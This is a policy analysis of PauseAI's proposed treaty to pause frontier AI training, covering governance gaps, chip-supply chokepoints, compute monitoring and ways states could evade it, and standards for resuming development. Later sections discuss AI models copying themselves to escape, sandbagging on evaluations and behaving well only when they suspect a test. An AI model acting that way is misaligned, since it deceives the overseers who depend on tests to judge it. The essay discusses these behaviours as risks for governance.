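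PauseAI has also been inconsistent about how many countries it needs. In October 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. Its feasibility page argues that few countries have to agree at first, because a ban in the United States, or even just California, would stop cutting-edge development while China remains "pretty far behind". These positions are compatible if the treaty starts small and grows, but the claim about China is out of date. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

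Even a treaty that every UN member signed would leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

How quickly a treaty takes effect depends on domestic politics as well as on the negotiators. The United States needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate to ratify a treaty, the highest bar among democracies (Uppsala University, 2026). In 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. In China, delays come mainly from strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries. The longer ratification takes, the more likely it is that a new government will take office and withdraw its country's support.

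An American president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political commitment instead of a treaty. That is faster, but a successor can quickly abandon it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. PauseAI wants a pause that begins soon and could last for decades, but a pause agreed this way would be among the easiest to undo.

### Penalties

PauseAI's 2025 proposal contains no penalties, but on its page about how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI writes that countries that break the treaty "should be punished". It adds that "economic sanctions may be sufficient, but military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". It does not define an extreme case or say who would identify one.

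MIRI's first draft is far more explicit. Any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if there were credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. Members could even target a country that never joined. They would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency, and keep any attack proportionate. They would also have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop. A single government could launch an attack on its own judgment, though the council would review it.

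The legal basis for this is weak. The UN Charter allows force when the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on a right to pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments reject. Members could promise, as the draft requires, not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a country outside the treaty.

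Miotti and Wasil include no penalties at all. Their members would report suspected violations to the Security Council and investigate credible threats.

PauseAI has accepted that force might be used but has not adopted any of MIRI's limits on it, and it should not be held to MIRI's version. This omission still matters, because any government considering the treaty would want to know when other members could attack its data centers.

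### What PauseAI leaves open

PauseAI's page is a list of demands and is far from a complete treaty. The table shows how two of the drafts cover matters that the 2025 version omits.

| Question | MIRI's first draft | Miotti and Wasil |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | All members vote on policy and budget; a council of 15 decides most other matters by majority | Members meet at least once a year; no voting rules |
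| Who pays? | All members, on a scale based on UN contributions | Not specified |
| Who changes the thresholds? | The agency's director proposes changes and the council approves them | Members review them yearly; a future agency would adjust them |
| How do members settle disputes? | The accused country has five days to explain itself, then the council can step in | Consultation, then other peaceful means |
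| How can a country leave? | 12 months' notice, and it must give up or disable its large chip clusters | 6 months' notice |

The drafts have gaps too. Miotti and Wasil left the agency itself to later negotiations. MIRI left many details to annexes it did not write, and admitted on the book's website that its authors were "not well-versed in international law". PauseAI also covers the use of AI, which MIRI's drafts largely leave alone, since they concentrate on training and allow people to keep using existing AI.

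Diplomats could settle the budget later without changing what PauseAI is asking for, but who pays matters because the countries that fund an agency also tend to control it. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, only the members of the council would pay, initially just the United States and China.

The treaty needs a procedure for changing its thresholds from the start. PauseAI lists its thresholds among the treaty measures but gives nobody the power to change them. In MIRI's first draft, an amendment to the main text fails if any member objects. Under that rule, a single country could keep an outdated limit in force, which is the kind of veto PauseAI wants to prevent. MIRI avoids the problem by letting the council change the thresholds without a formal amendment. In an emergency, the director could change them alone for 30 days. Scher and colleagues keep the emergency power, but either the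 United States or China could then let the change lapse.

The most serious omission is a rule on withdrawal, because PauseAI wants the pause to last as long as it takes to make AI safe. Under Miotti and Wasil's rules, a government that lost patience could be training without restriction six months later. MIRI would require a departing country to first give up its chip clusters and chip-making equipment, which would make leaving far less attractive. It would also make governments more reluctant to join, since they would have to accept that leaving means losing their AI industry.

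## How would chips be used to enforce the pause?

A limit on training works only if the agency can tell when somebody breaks it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* sets out a plan to do this by controlling chips. Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each, or about $250 million in total.

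A training run at PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP now takes about 10,000 Nvidia H100s for a month, or 800 for a year. The H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so one chip does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At the mid-2025 price of about $30,000 each, 800 chips would cost about $24 million, which most criminals couldn't afford but a government or a mid-sized company easily could.

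### The supply chain

Making these chips involves several steps that one firm or a handful of firms dominate. PauseAI wants governments to intervene at these chokepoints.

Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of these machines, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors. The Dutch government already requires a permit to export the machines, and it could refuse all permits under a treaty. The machines also have remote off-switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, so PauseAI writes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". This is an overstatement, because switching off the machines would stop the supply of new chips, including those for phones, but leave existing AI chips running.

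TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) reports that almost all advanced processors are made there. A government could license TSMC's factories and cap their output. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, so two governments could ration most of the supply. The next step, called packaging, joins the memory to the processor. PauseAI names the Taiwanese firm ASE as probably the largest packager for AI chips, but by 2026 TSMC dominated the advanced packaging that frontier chips use, and no other company could match its scale. Taiwan is therefore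 a chokepoint for both making the processors and packaging them.

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not make them. AMD, Google and others design the rest. A government could require designers to build in the controls that PauseAI's plan relies on, and could decide which customers may buy the chips.

PauseAI also lists Groq, an American chip designer that has made AI chips on an older 14-nanometre process, as a potential chokepoint. This looks more like a gap in enforcement, because more factories can use that process and it does not need EUV machines. However, Groq built its chips for running models, and a rival would struggle to train a frontier model on them.

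*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate this supply chain. It also argues that inspectors could let factories keep making phone chips, because AI chips are different enough to recognise.

### China's own chips

China is the country most likely to build a separate supply chain. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones. According to PauseAI's page, whose market facts date from about 2024, SMIC was making 7-nanometre AI chips, about three years behind TSMC, and could make 5-nanometre chips, though many came out faulty. China's own lithography company, SMEE, was still at 28 nanometres. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

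Experts disagree about how far China has come since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, cites one assessment that China is generations behind in EUV lithography and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a government that cares more about supply than profit can accept many faulty chips, and good design can make up for some of the lag in manufacturing. According to Epoch AI data in *How to Catch a GPU*, owners in China held at least 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 6%. That figure includes imported chips, so it does not show how many China makes.

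For a treaty, who controls the factories matters more than the exact gap. The Dutch and Taiwanese chokepoints can restrain a country that refuses to join, as long as it depends on imports, but they cannot stop SMIC. As China's production grows, the treaty will depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories, and therefore on China's consent. Strict export controls may speed up that growth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic model in which controls that are too tight push the rival country to develop its own chips sooner.

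### Watching from outside

Controlling the factories would limit new chips, but the agency would also have to find the ones already sold. PauseAI takes its list of ten verification methods from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Governments could use five of them without the suspect country's permission.

Satellites can spot a data center by its buildings, cooling equipment and heat. A government could hide it by building underground and pumping the heat into a lake or the sea. Electricity records can reveal a large load that never drops at night, but bitcoin mines and smelters look similar, and a data center built inside a power plant might not appear in the records. Customs records can show a sudden rise in chip imports, though not chips that a country makes itself. Banks can flag large purchases of AI hardware, but buyers can hide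 behind shell companies. Employees can report what they see, so a cheating government would keep the project small and secret. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular staff interviews, so that people could talk without having to seek out an inspector.

How well satellites and electricity records work depends on the site's size. The times below use the same H100 assumptions as before, and the last two columns come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

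| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 100 MW | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 10 MW | Satellites mostly find it, unless somebody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 9–10 months | 1 MW | Its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

The satellite evidence is limited to one open-source classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a site of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run within a year, and outside monitoring could easily miss it. PauseAI's statement that training runs "are hard to hide" is true of the largest runs, which use far more than 10^25 FLOP, but not of runs just above its limit.

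Hiding a large site would still be difficult. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a data center inside a mountain with its own diesel generators. Running 10,000 advanced chips there would take about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20.

A country could also split a run between several small sites. Developers normally keep the chips together because they have to exchange data constantly during training, but newer methods need much less of this. Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2025 that they could train with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and get comparable results. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, spread across several continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At the time of the research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such projects had trained models of up to about 10 billion parameters. They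 used well under a hundredth of PauseAI's compute limit, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

Al Ramiah and colleagues considered limiting how many chips can communicate at high speed, which governments could do fairly quickly by restricting the cables in data centers. They doubt that this limit would be useful for long.

Splitting a training run across sites hides the buildings but does not reduce the number of chips needed. Somebody still has to obtain 800 chips for a year, or 10,000 for a month, so counting chips as they leave the factory is a better defence than searching for buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion. If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins.

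### Inspecting on site

Three methods need the suspect country's permission. At a data center, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs. At a chip factory, they could count the lithography machines to estimate the factory's maximum output. At an AI developer, they would review code and interview staff. Operators could hide equipment or falsify the logs, and a developer could move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer. Developers would also worry about exposing trade secrets.

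In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment's allegation that the men tried to deceive inspectors by setting up non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the servers they had shipped. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works and verify everyone's identity.

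They also propose asking owners to send in specific, randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The disruption would be small, because data centers already swap out faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45% each year. But the agency would need secure places to receive the chips and staff who could recognise fakes.

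Even good inspections of declared sites can miss a secret one. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because it concentrated on declared facilities. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The agency PauseAI proposes would probably need the same help, and most of it would come from the United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from cheating.

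### Chips that report on themselves

The last two methods rely on the chip. A trusted server checks the chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem further away. But ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so if the system is calibrated to normal internet speeds, a smuggler with a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over one of the servers could fake the result.

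Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (software stored on the chip) would cost under $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The checks do not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship, when it is easiest to steal.

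The other method, chip-based reporting, would have the chip send an alert when somebody uses it in a forbidden way, such as connecting it to too many others. Wasil and colleagues give a precedent: Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected when somebody was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and slowed the mining down. The precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released software in 2021 that lifted the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had programs that got round it completely. A government trying to build a superintelligence would put in a lot more effort than miners trying to make some extra money.

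### PauseAI's five-part plan

PauseAI wants to go beyond detection and give governments a way to stop chips from working. Its plan has five parts.

The first is to design firmware that makes chips need a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose 2025 paper sets out this "Compute Pause Button" in more detail, call the method offline licensing. It would work as follows:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of operations and counts down as it works.
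2. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically. In one design by the research organisation RAND, it drops to 1% of its normal speed.
3. The owner asks the licensing body for more.
4. The body sends a licence signed with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and resets its allowance.

The owner can load the licence by hand, so the method also works on chips without an internet connection. Intel already sells extra features on some of its processors in a similar way. To pause AI development, the licensing body would stop issuing licences.

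The chip counts operations regardless of their purpose. Suppose the licensing body gives each H100 enough operations for a year of normal work, so that companies can keep serving customers with existing models. Any owner of 800 chips could then use that allowance for a training run at PauseAI's limit. A smaller allowance would stop the run but also shut down the service. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in which a developer divides one large run into many small ones. Licences would therefore work well as an emergency stop for all AI, but enforcing a pause on training alone would also require inspectors who know what each owner is doing.

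The second part is to force chip designers to adopt the firmware. There are few designers and most are American, so a US law would cover most of them, though Chinese designers would need a Chinese law. Getting the firmware onto chips that people already own is harder. An owner who plans to cheat can refuse the update, and the firmware on today's chips was not designed to resist tampering by the owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low.

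Third, one authority would issue the licences and hold the secret keys. Whoever holds the keys could switch off much of the world's AI, and anyone who stole them could license any chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, since few governments would let a foreign body disable their computers. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve each licence. But if all of them had to agree, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, and if a majority were enough, it could shut down the chips of the rest. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system.

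The fourth part is a register of existing chips. PauseAI suggests listing every company and data center that has them, calling each one, and later getting them to update the chips' firmware. Epoch AI has already used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but it could place only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, in particular buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Most of these probably belong to small, legitimate owners, but a banned training run needs only a tiny fraction of that number.

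The fifth part is investment in tamper-proof hardware. PauseAI favours flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which do not exist yet. They would seal each AI chip in a secure box with a small second processor that monitors everything the chip does. The second processor would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total compute behind a finished model, even if the developer had trained it in pieces. This would solve the problem that licences have with divided runs. If somebody opened the box, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

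### How ready the technology is

The two most detailed assessments agree that the strongest controls will take years.

| Mechanism | Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Not rated | Possible now |
| Checking location by reply time | Not rated | Near-term |
| Licences enforced by firmware | Within a year | Near-term using existing security features; needs research to resist a government |
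| Limits on connections between chips | Under a year | Near-term for limits on cabling; speculative for limits built into chips |
| Counting operations with tamper-proof hardware | Several years | Needs research |

Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2027, a treaty could not rely on these controls until the early 2030s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and warns that chip production may have spread to more countries by the time those mechanisms are ready.

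The same paper argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs a company more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be slow and would leave traces that inspectors could find. A bigger danger is that a government could secretly alter the design or the factory process, which would compromise every chip in a production run.

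A pause would not have to wait for any of this. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would move AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could watch them directly. *How to Catch a GPU* adds cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of a sample of the declared work. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut. This approach is crude and very intrusive, but it uses existing technology. PauseAI's page puts firmware first and mentions inspections only in its list of verification methods. For a treaty in the next few years, inspections should probably come first.

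### Limits on progress

Every method described so far becomes harder to use as training gets cheaper. PauseAI expects that a potential superintelligence could eventually cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. A chip ten times as fast as the H100 would cut the number needed for a year-long run at the present limit from 800 to 80. If better algorithms also cut the necessary compute to a tenth, eight chips would be enough, and one standard server holds that many.

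PauseAI therefore wants governments to consider two further limits. The first would restrict advances in hardware, including lithography, chip design and new technologies such as photonic and quantum computers. Governments could enforce part of this at the chokepoints by forbidding ASML to sell better machines and having inspectors check what TSMC makes. But phones, scientific computing and medical equipment also benefit from better lithography, and PauseAI does not explain how to slow AI chips without slowing the rest. Restricting chip design would be harder, because thousands of engineers work on it and factories can make better designs with old processes.

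The second limit is on publishing more efficient training algorithms and runtime improvements. In its 2024 and 2025 proposals, PauseAI cited the ban on "illegal pornographic media" as a precedent. *Building the Pause Button* likewise points to child pornography, which is illegal to make, share or possess. Police can recognise an illegal image when they find it, and nobody has a legitimate use for it. But an efficient algorithm looks much like any other piece of mathematics, and the narrow AI that PauseAI wants to leave alone would use it too. By April 2026 PauseAI had switched to biosecurity, which is a better precedent because biologists also face the problem that the same research can help or harm.

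Someone who obtains the recipe for a dangerous organism must still do the difficult work of growing and handling it, whereas someone who obtains a leaked algorithm needs little besides chips. The agency could not recall the algorithm, and inspectors could not find it the way they could find a training run, which uses electricity and needs a building.

If Anyone Builds It argues for banning the research itself as well as its publication. Judging by the staff of the top companies, it estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, though the true figure could be much higher. Most of them would obey a law, and governments could pay some to work on other things, as the United States did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. It also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which biologists voluntarily gave up certain experiments on DNA. It concedes that a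 ban would not stop everyone, but predicts that the remaining researchers would make slower progress without funding or colleagues. This is plausible for humans, but less so now that AI systems do part of the research, because a small secret team can use them to replace some of the missing colleagues. Scher and colleagues also include a research ban, and concede that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

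The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues want for lowering the compute limit would learn about most efficiency gains from published work. Under a ban on publication, the agency would need a confidential way for researchers to report their findings, or it would not know how far to lower the limit.

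## What would a developer have to show before training or release could resume?

PauseAI's proposal of February 2025 would let developers train a general model above the threshold only if its safety "can be guaranteed". They could deploy a model only after "no dangerous capabilities are present".

The training rule applies before the model exists, so nobody can test it yet, and any guarantee would have to come from understanding how the developer plans to build it. The deployment rule applies to a finished model. Independent red-teamers, who try to make a model do harmful things, would check it against a list of dangerous capabilities that could change over time. A model above the training threshold has to satisfy both rules, and one below it only the deployment rule.

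PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* gives two examples of capabilities that no model should ever have. One is copying itself, which could let it escape to other machines. The other is making more powerful AI models. Researchers have built tests for both, but it is much harder to set a limit for the second. AI systems already do part of the work that produces their successors, and PauseAI doesn't specify how large a part would be too much.

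Even with better tests, the deployment rule would have a problem, because a safe model can have dangerous capabilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user cause harm. A superintelligence would be better than people at almost everything, including hacking and biology, so it would fail PauseAI's deployment rule however safe it was. Yet the April 2026 version of the proposal sets out who could block "a safe superhuman AI system", so PauseAI evidently expects that one might otherwise be deployed. The rule would make more sense if it banned only dangerous capabilities that the developer cannot keep out of the wrong hands.

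### Models already in use

PauseAI promises in its FAQ that existing AI would mostly stay legal, which implies that companies could keep selling their current models without passing the deployment test. Updates are a harder case because companies often change a model while customers are using it. The agency would have to test every minor fix if each change counted as a new deployment, but if no changes counted, a company could turn an exempt model into a much more capable one without any test.

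PauseAI seems to use "deployment" to mean public release. It warns that things "can go wrong even before deployment", inside a laboratory, "before the model is publicly available". Under this definition, a company would not need approval to use a model for its own research.

PauseAI argues that the training rule should stop a dangerous model from existing. That works for large models trained after the treaty takes effect, but it does not cover a model that a company finished earlier and never released, or one below the threshold that turns out to be more capable than expected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before the systems it covers are "used or deployed". PauseAI could close most of the gap by adopting that wording.

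### Four standards of safety

PauseAI describes the level of safety it wants in several ways, and they are not equally demanding.

| PauseAI's wording | Where it appears | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| "until we know how to build them safely" | 2024 and 2025 proposals, main demand | A known safe method, though nobody in particular has to confirm it |
| "if their safety can be guaranteed" | The same proposals, treaty measures | A guarantee of unstated strength |
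| "provably safe AI" | FAQ and page on how a pause might go wrong | A proof, which in the strict sense means a mathematical one |
| "good enough consensus" | Page on how a pause might go wrong | Broad agreement that people know how to build aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) |

If most safety researchers agreed that a training method works but nobody could prove it, the method would meet the consensus standard but not the proof standard. A method with a valid proof whose assumptions half the field rejected would meet only the proof standard.

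One of the main worries about a pause is that it might never end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that fear of AI could one day go too far. PauseAI replies that the risk is manageable if everybody knows in advance when development should resume. But the page that makes this argument gives both the consensus standard and the proof standard, so a government reading it would not know which one to write into a treaty.

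The consensus also has to cover aligned AI "not matter how powerful" it is. Taken literally, this would require developers to solve the problem for superintelligence before training a model slightly better than GPT-4. Even researchers who want mathematical guarantees ask for less. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) tie the necessary precautions to how capable a system is. They use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, where level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities and level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They expect testing to become increasingly inadequate from level 3 upwards. PauseAI could adopt a similar scale and still demand a guarantee for the most capable systems.

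Other proposals set different conditions for ending a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a review process. A government could meet that condition by itself without any technical progress, which is presumably why the bill also bans superintelligence outright. Scher and colleagues are closer to PauseAI. They would halt development until it could "proceed safely", and warn that this could take decades because the field is immature and researchers understand little of what happens inside large models.

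### What a proof of safety would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues give the most developed account of what "provably safe" could mean. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check that the system meets the specification.

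For example, an AI system might design new medicines. The world model would predict what each molecule does in the body, the specification would limit how harmful a molecule may be, and the verifier would reject any design it could not show to be under that limit. Nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with its designs, because the verifier could check each one before anybody made it.

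The guarantee could be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on how often it does. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level of risk, the way regulators set limits on accidents in other industries. PauseAI has not given a number, so its "guaranteed" could mean anything from a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster to none.

A proof applies to the world model, and the real world may be different. Dalrymple and colleagues put this into a formula. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the system takes n steps, then a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

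(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a million steps, which takes less than 12 days. The system might well be much safer, but the proof no longer shows it. Keeping the guarantee at 99% for a million steps would require a world model that is wrong at most about once in 100 million steps.

Critics doubt that anybody can build a world model that good for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that its lander's software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

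Biology is even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of what anybody could do. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years.

A commenter on that essay objected that supporters of the approach mostly want narrower proofs, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens or that an AI chip works in only one place. The objection is fair, and such proofs could help enforce a pause. But they would not show that a general AI system is safe to train, which PauseAI requires before a pause can end.

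Writing the specification is also difficult. A rule that a car must not hit anything is fairly easy to formalise, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a rule against a chatbot giving "harmful" advice is hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

They have two main replies to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. The second is that an AI system could take over only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That conclusion is too strong, because a guarantee has to cover every way the system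 could do harm, not just the events that affect a particular plan.

### Whether better AI mathematicians help

Finding proofs was once a serious obstacle too. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that AI would transform this work. He also explained that people could trust a proof too long for them to read, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a program of about 350 lines can check it.

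His prediction came true in 2026, when AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer could check. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* had suggested that major help from AI would arrive only with superintelligence, if at all, though it accepted that AI would probably get better at proving things. Its main doubts were about the world model and the specification.

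One of the 2026 results illustrates those doubts. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of flowing fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof is correct about the equations, but real water never moves infinitely fast, so by that point the equations have stopped describing water.

AI could also help to write world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but these would be harder for people to check than proofs. A short program can confirm that a proof is valid, but no similar check can confirm that a model of human society includes everything important. An untrustworthy AI could leave out exactly the events that mattered.

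Tegmark also proposes extracting what a trained model has learned and rewriting it as ordinary software. In a small test, his group trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically turned its method into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. This approach became more promising in 2026, since AI is now good at both programming and proof. But addition has an exact definition of success, which most chatbot tasks lack.

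The maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, raised two other objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. First, even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for existing verification tools. Second, ordinary software will probably not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies would have little reason to switch. A pause would weaken the second objection, because the companies' rivals could not train bigger models either.

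Tegmark's policy proposal is less strict than PauseAI's FAQ. He would outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks provable safety bounds, or at least "quantitative safety bounds", and compares this to the rules for medicines. Drug regulators require evidence of how often a drug causes harm, not a proof of safety, and then decide whether that rate is acceptable. PauseAI could defend this standard more easily than "provably safe" if developers had a reliable way to produce the evidence.

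### Why evaluations are not enough

The most obvious source of such evidence is dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specified harmful things. PauseAI wants these tests done before deployment, but its 2024 and 2025 proposals both warn against relying on them fully. One reason is that a model that can improve or copy itself may begin to cause harm in the laboratory, before anybody tests it for release.

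Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. When a model fails, the tester may have used the wrong prompt or given up too soon. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a review from the French Center for AI Safety, lists this among the main problems with evaluations, along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

The usual remedy is to look for warning signs. As *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes it, evaluators work out which weaker abilities would appear before a dangerous one and design tasks that need them, and development stops if the model succeeds. This works only if the warning sign appears far enough ahead of the danger. Suppose a company tests its models each time training compute has grown fourfold, but a doubling is enough to go from the warning sign to the full ability. The model could show no warning sign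 at one test and be dangerous by the next.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Reducing that chance to 5% would take three million miles. The result also holds only if conditions stay the same. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

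Testing seemed more reassuring when models were weaker. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told Transformer (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, 2025) that companies implicitly relied on low scores to show that their models were safe. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anybody make a bioweapon. Once models pass such tests, companies have to argue that a model would not do harm even though it could, or that their safeguards would stop it. Either claim is much harder to show, because it depends on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

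Dalrymple and colleagues worried in 2024 that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Late in 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a leading model often suspected it was in a test. Suspicion doesn't show that a model would act differently elsewhere, and a model might be equally suspicious in ordinary use. But the result makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside it, and supports PauseAI's view that a release decision should not depend on tests alone.

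Outside assessors now have much better access than when PauseAI wrote its rule. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with four assessors that allow it to remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. This access is closer to the independent scrutiny PauseAI wants, and it lets assessors see how a company uses its models internally as well as the models themselves. But the companies grant it voluntarily, and although assessors can publish a warning, they cannot stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, no US federal law requires an evaluation before release.

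PauseAI has not always been so wary of evaluations. On its page about them, it also writes that the world should press the "Pause Button" when they show "we're entering the danger zone". That would make the pause depend on test results, whereas the 2025 proposal calls for countries to pause "right now". The pause can't have both triggers, and anyone who doubts the tests should prefer the earlier one.

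### Democratic control

PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 proposals require "strong democratic control" over building and deploying AI, as well as safety. A safe superintelligence would do what its owner wanted, which could give the owner enormous power over everyone else. Da Rui and Fournes accuse the leading companies of worrying too little about this concentration of power and about whose values their systems should follow.

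The coalition veto in the April 2026 version turns this principle into a voting rule. According to PauseAI, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could also object to the details of a deployment, such as the instructions the system receives or the values its developers give it.

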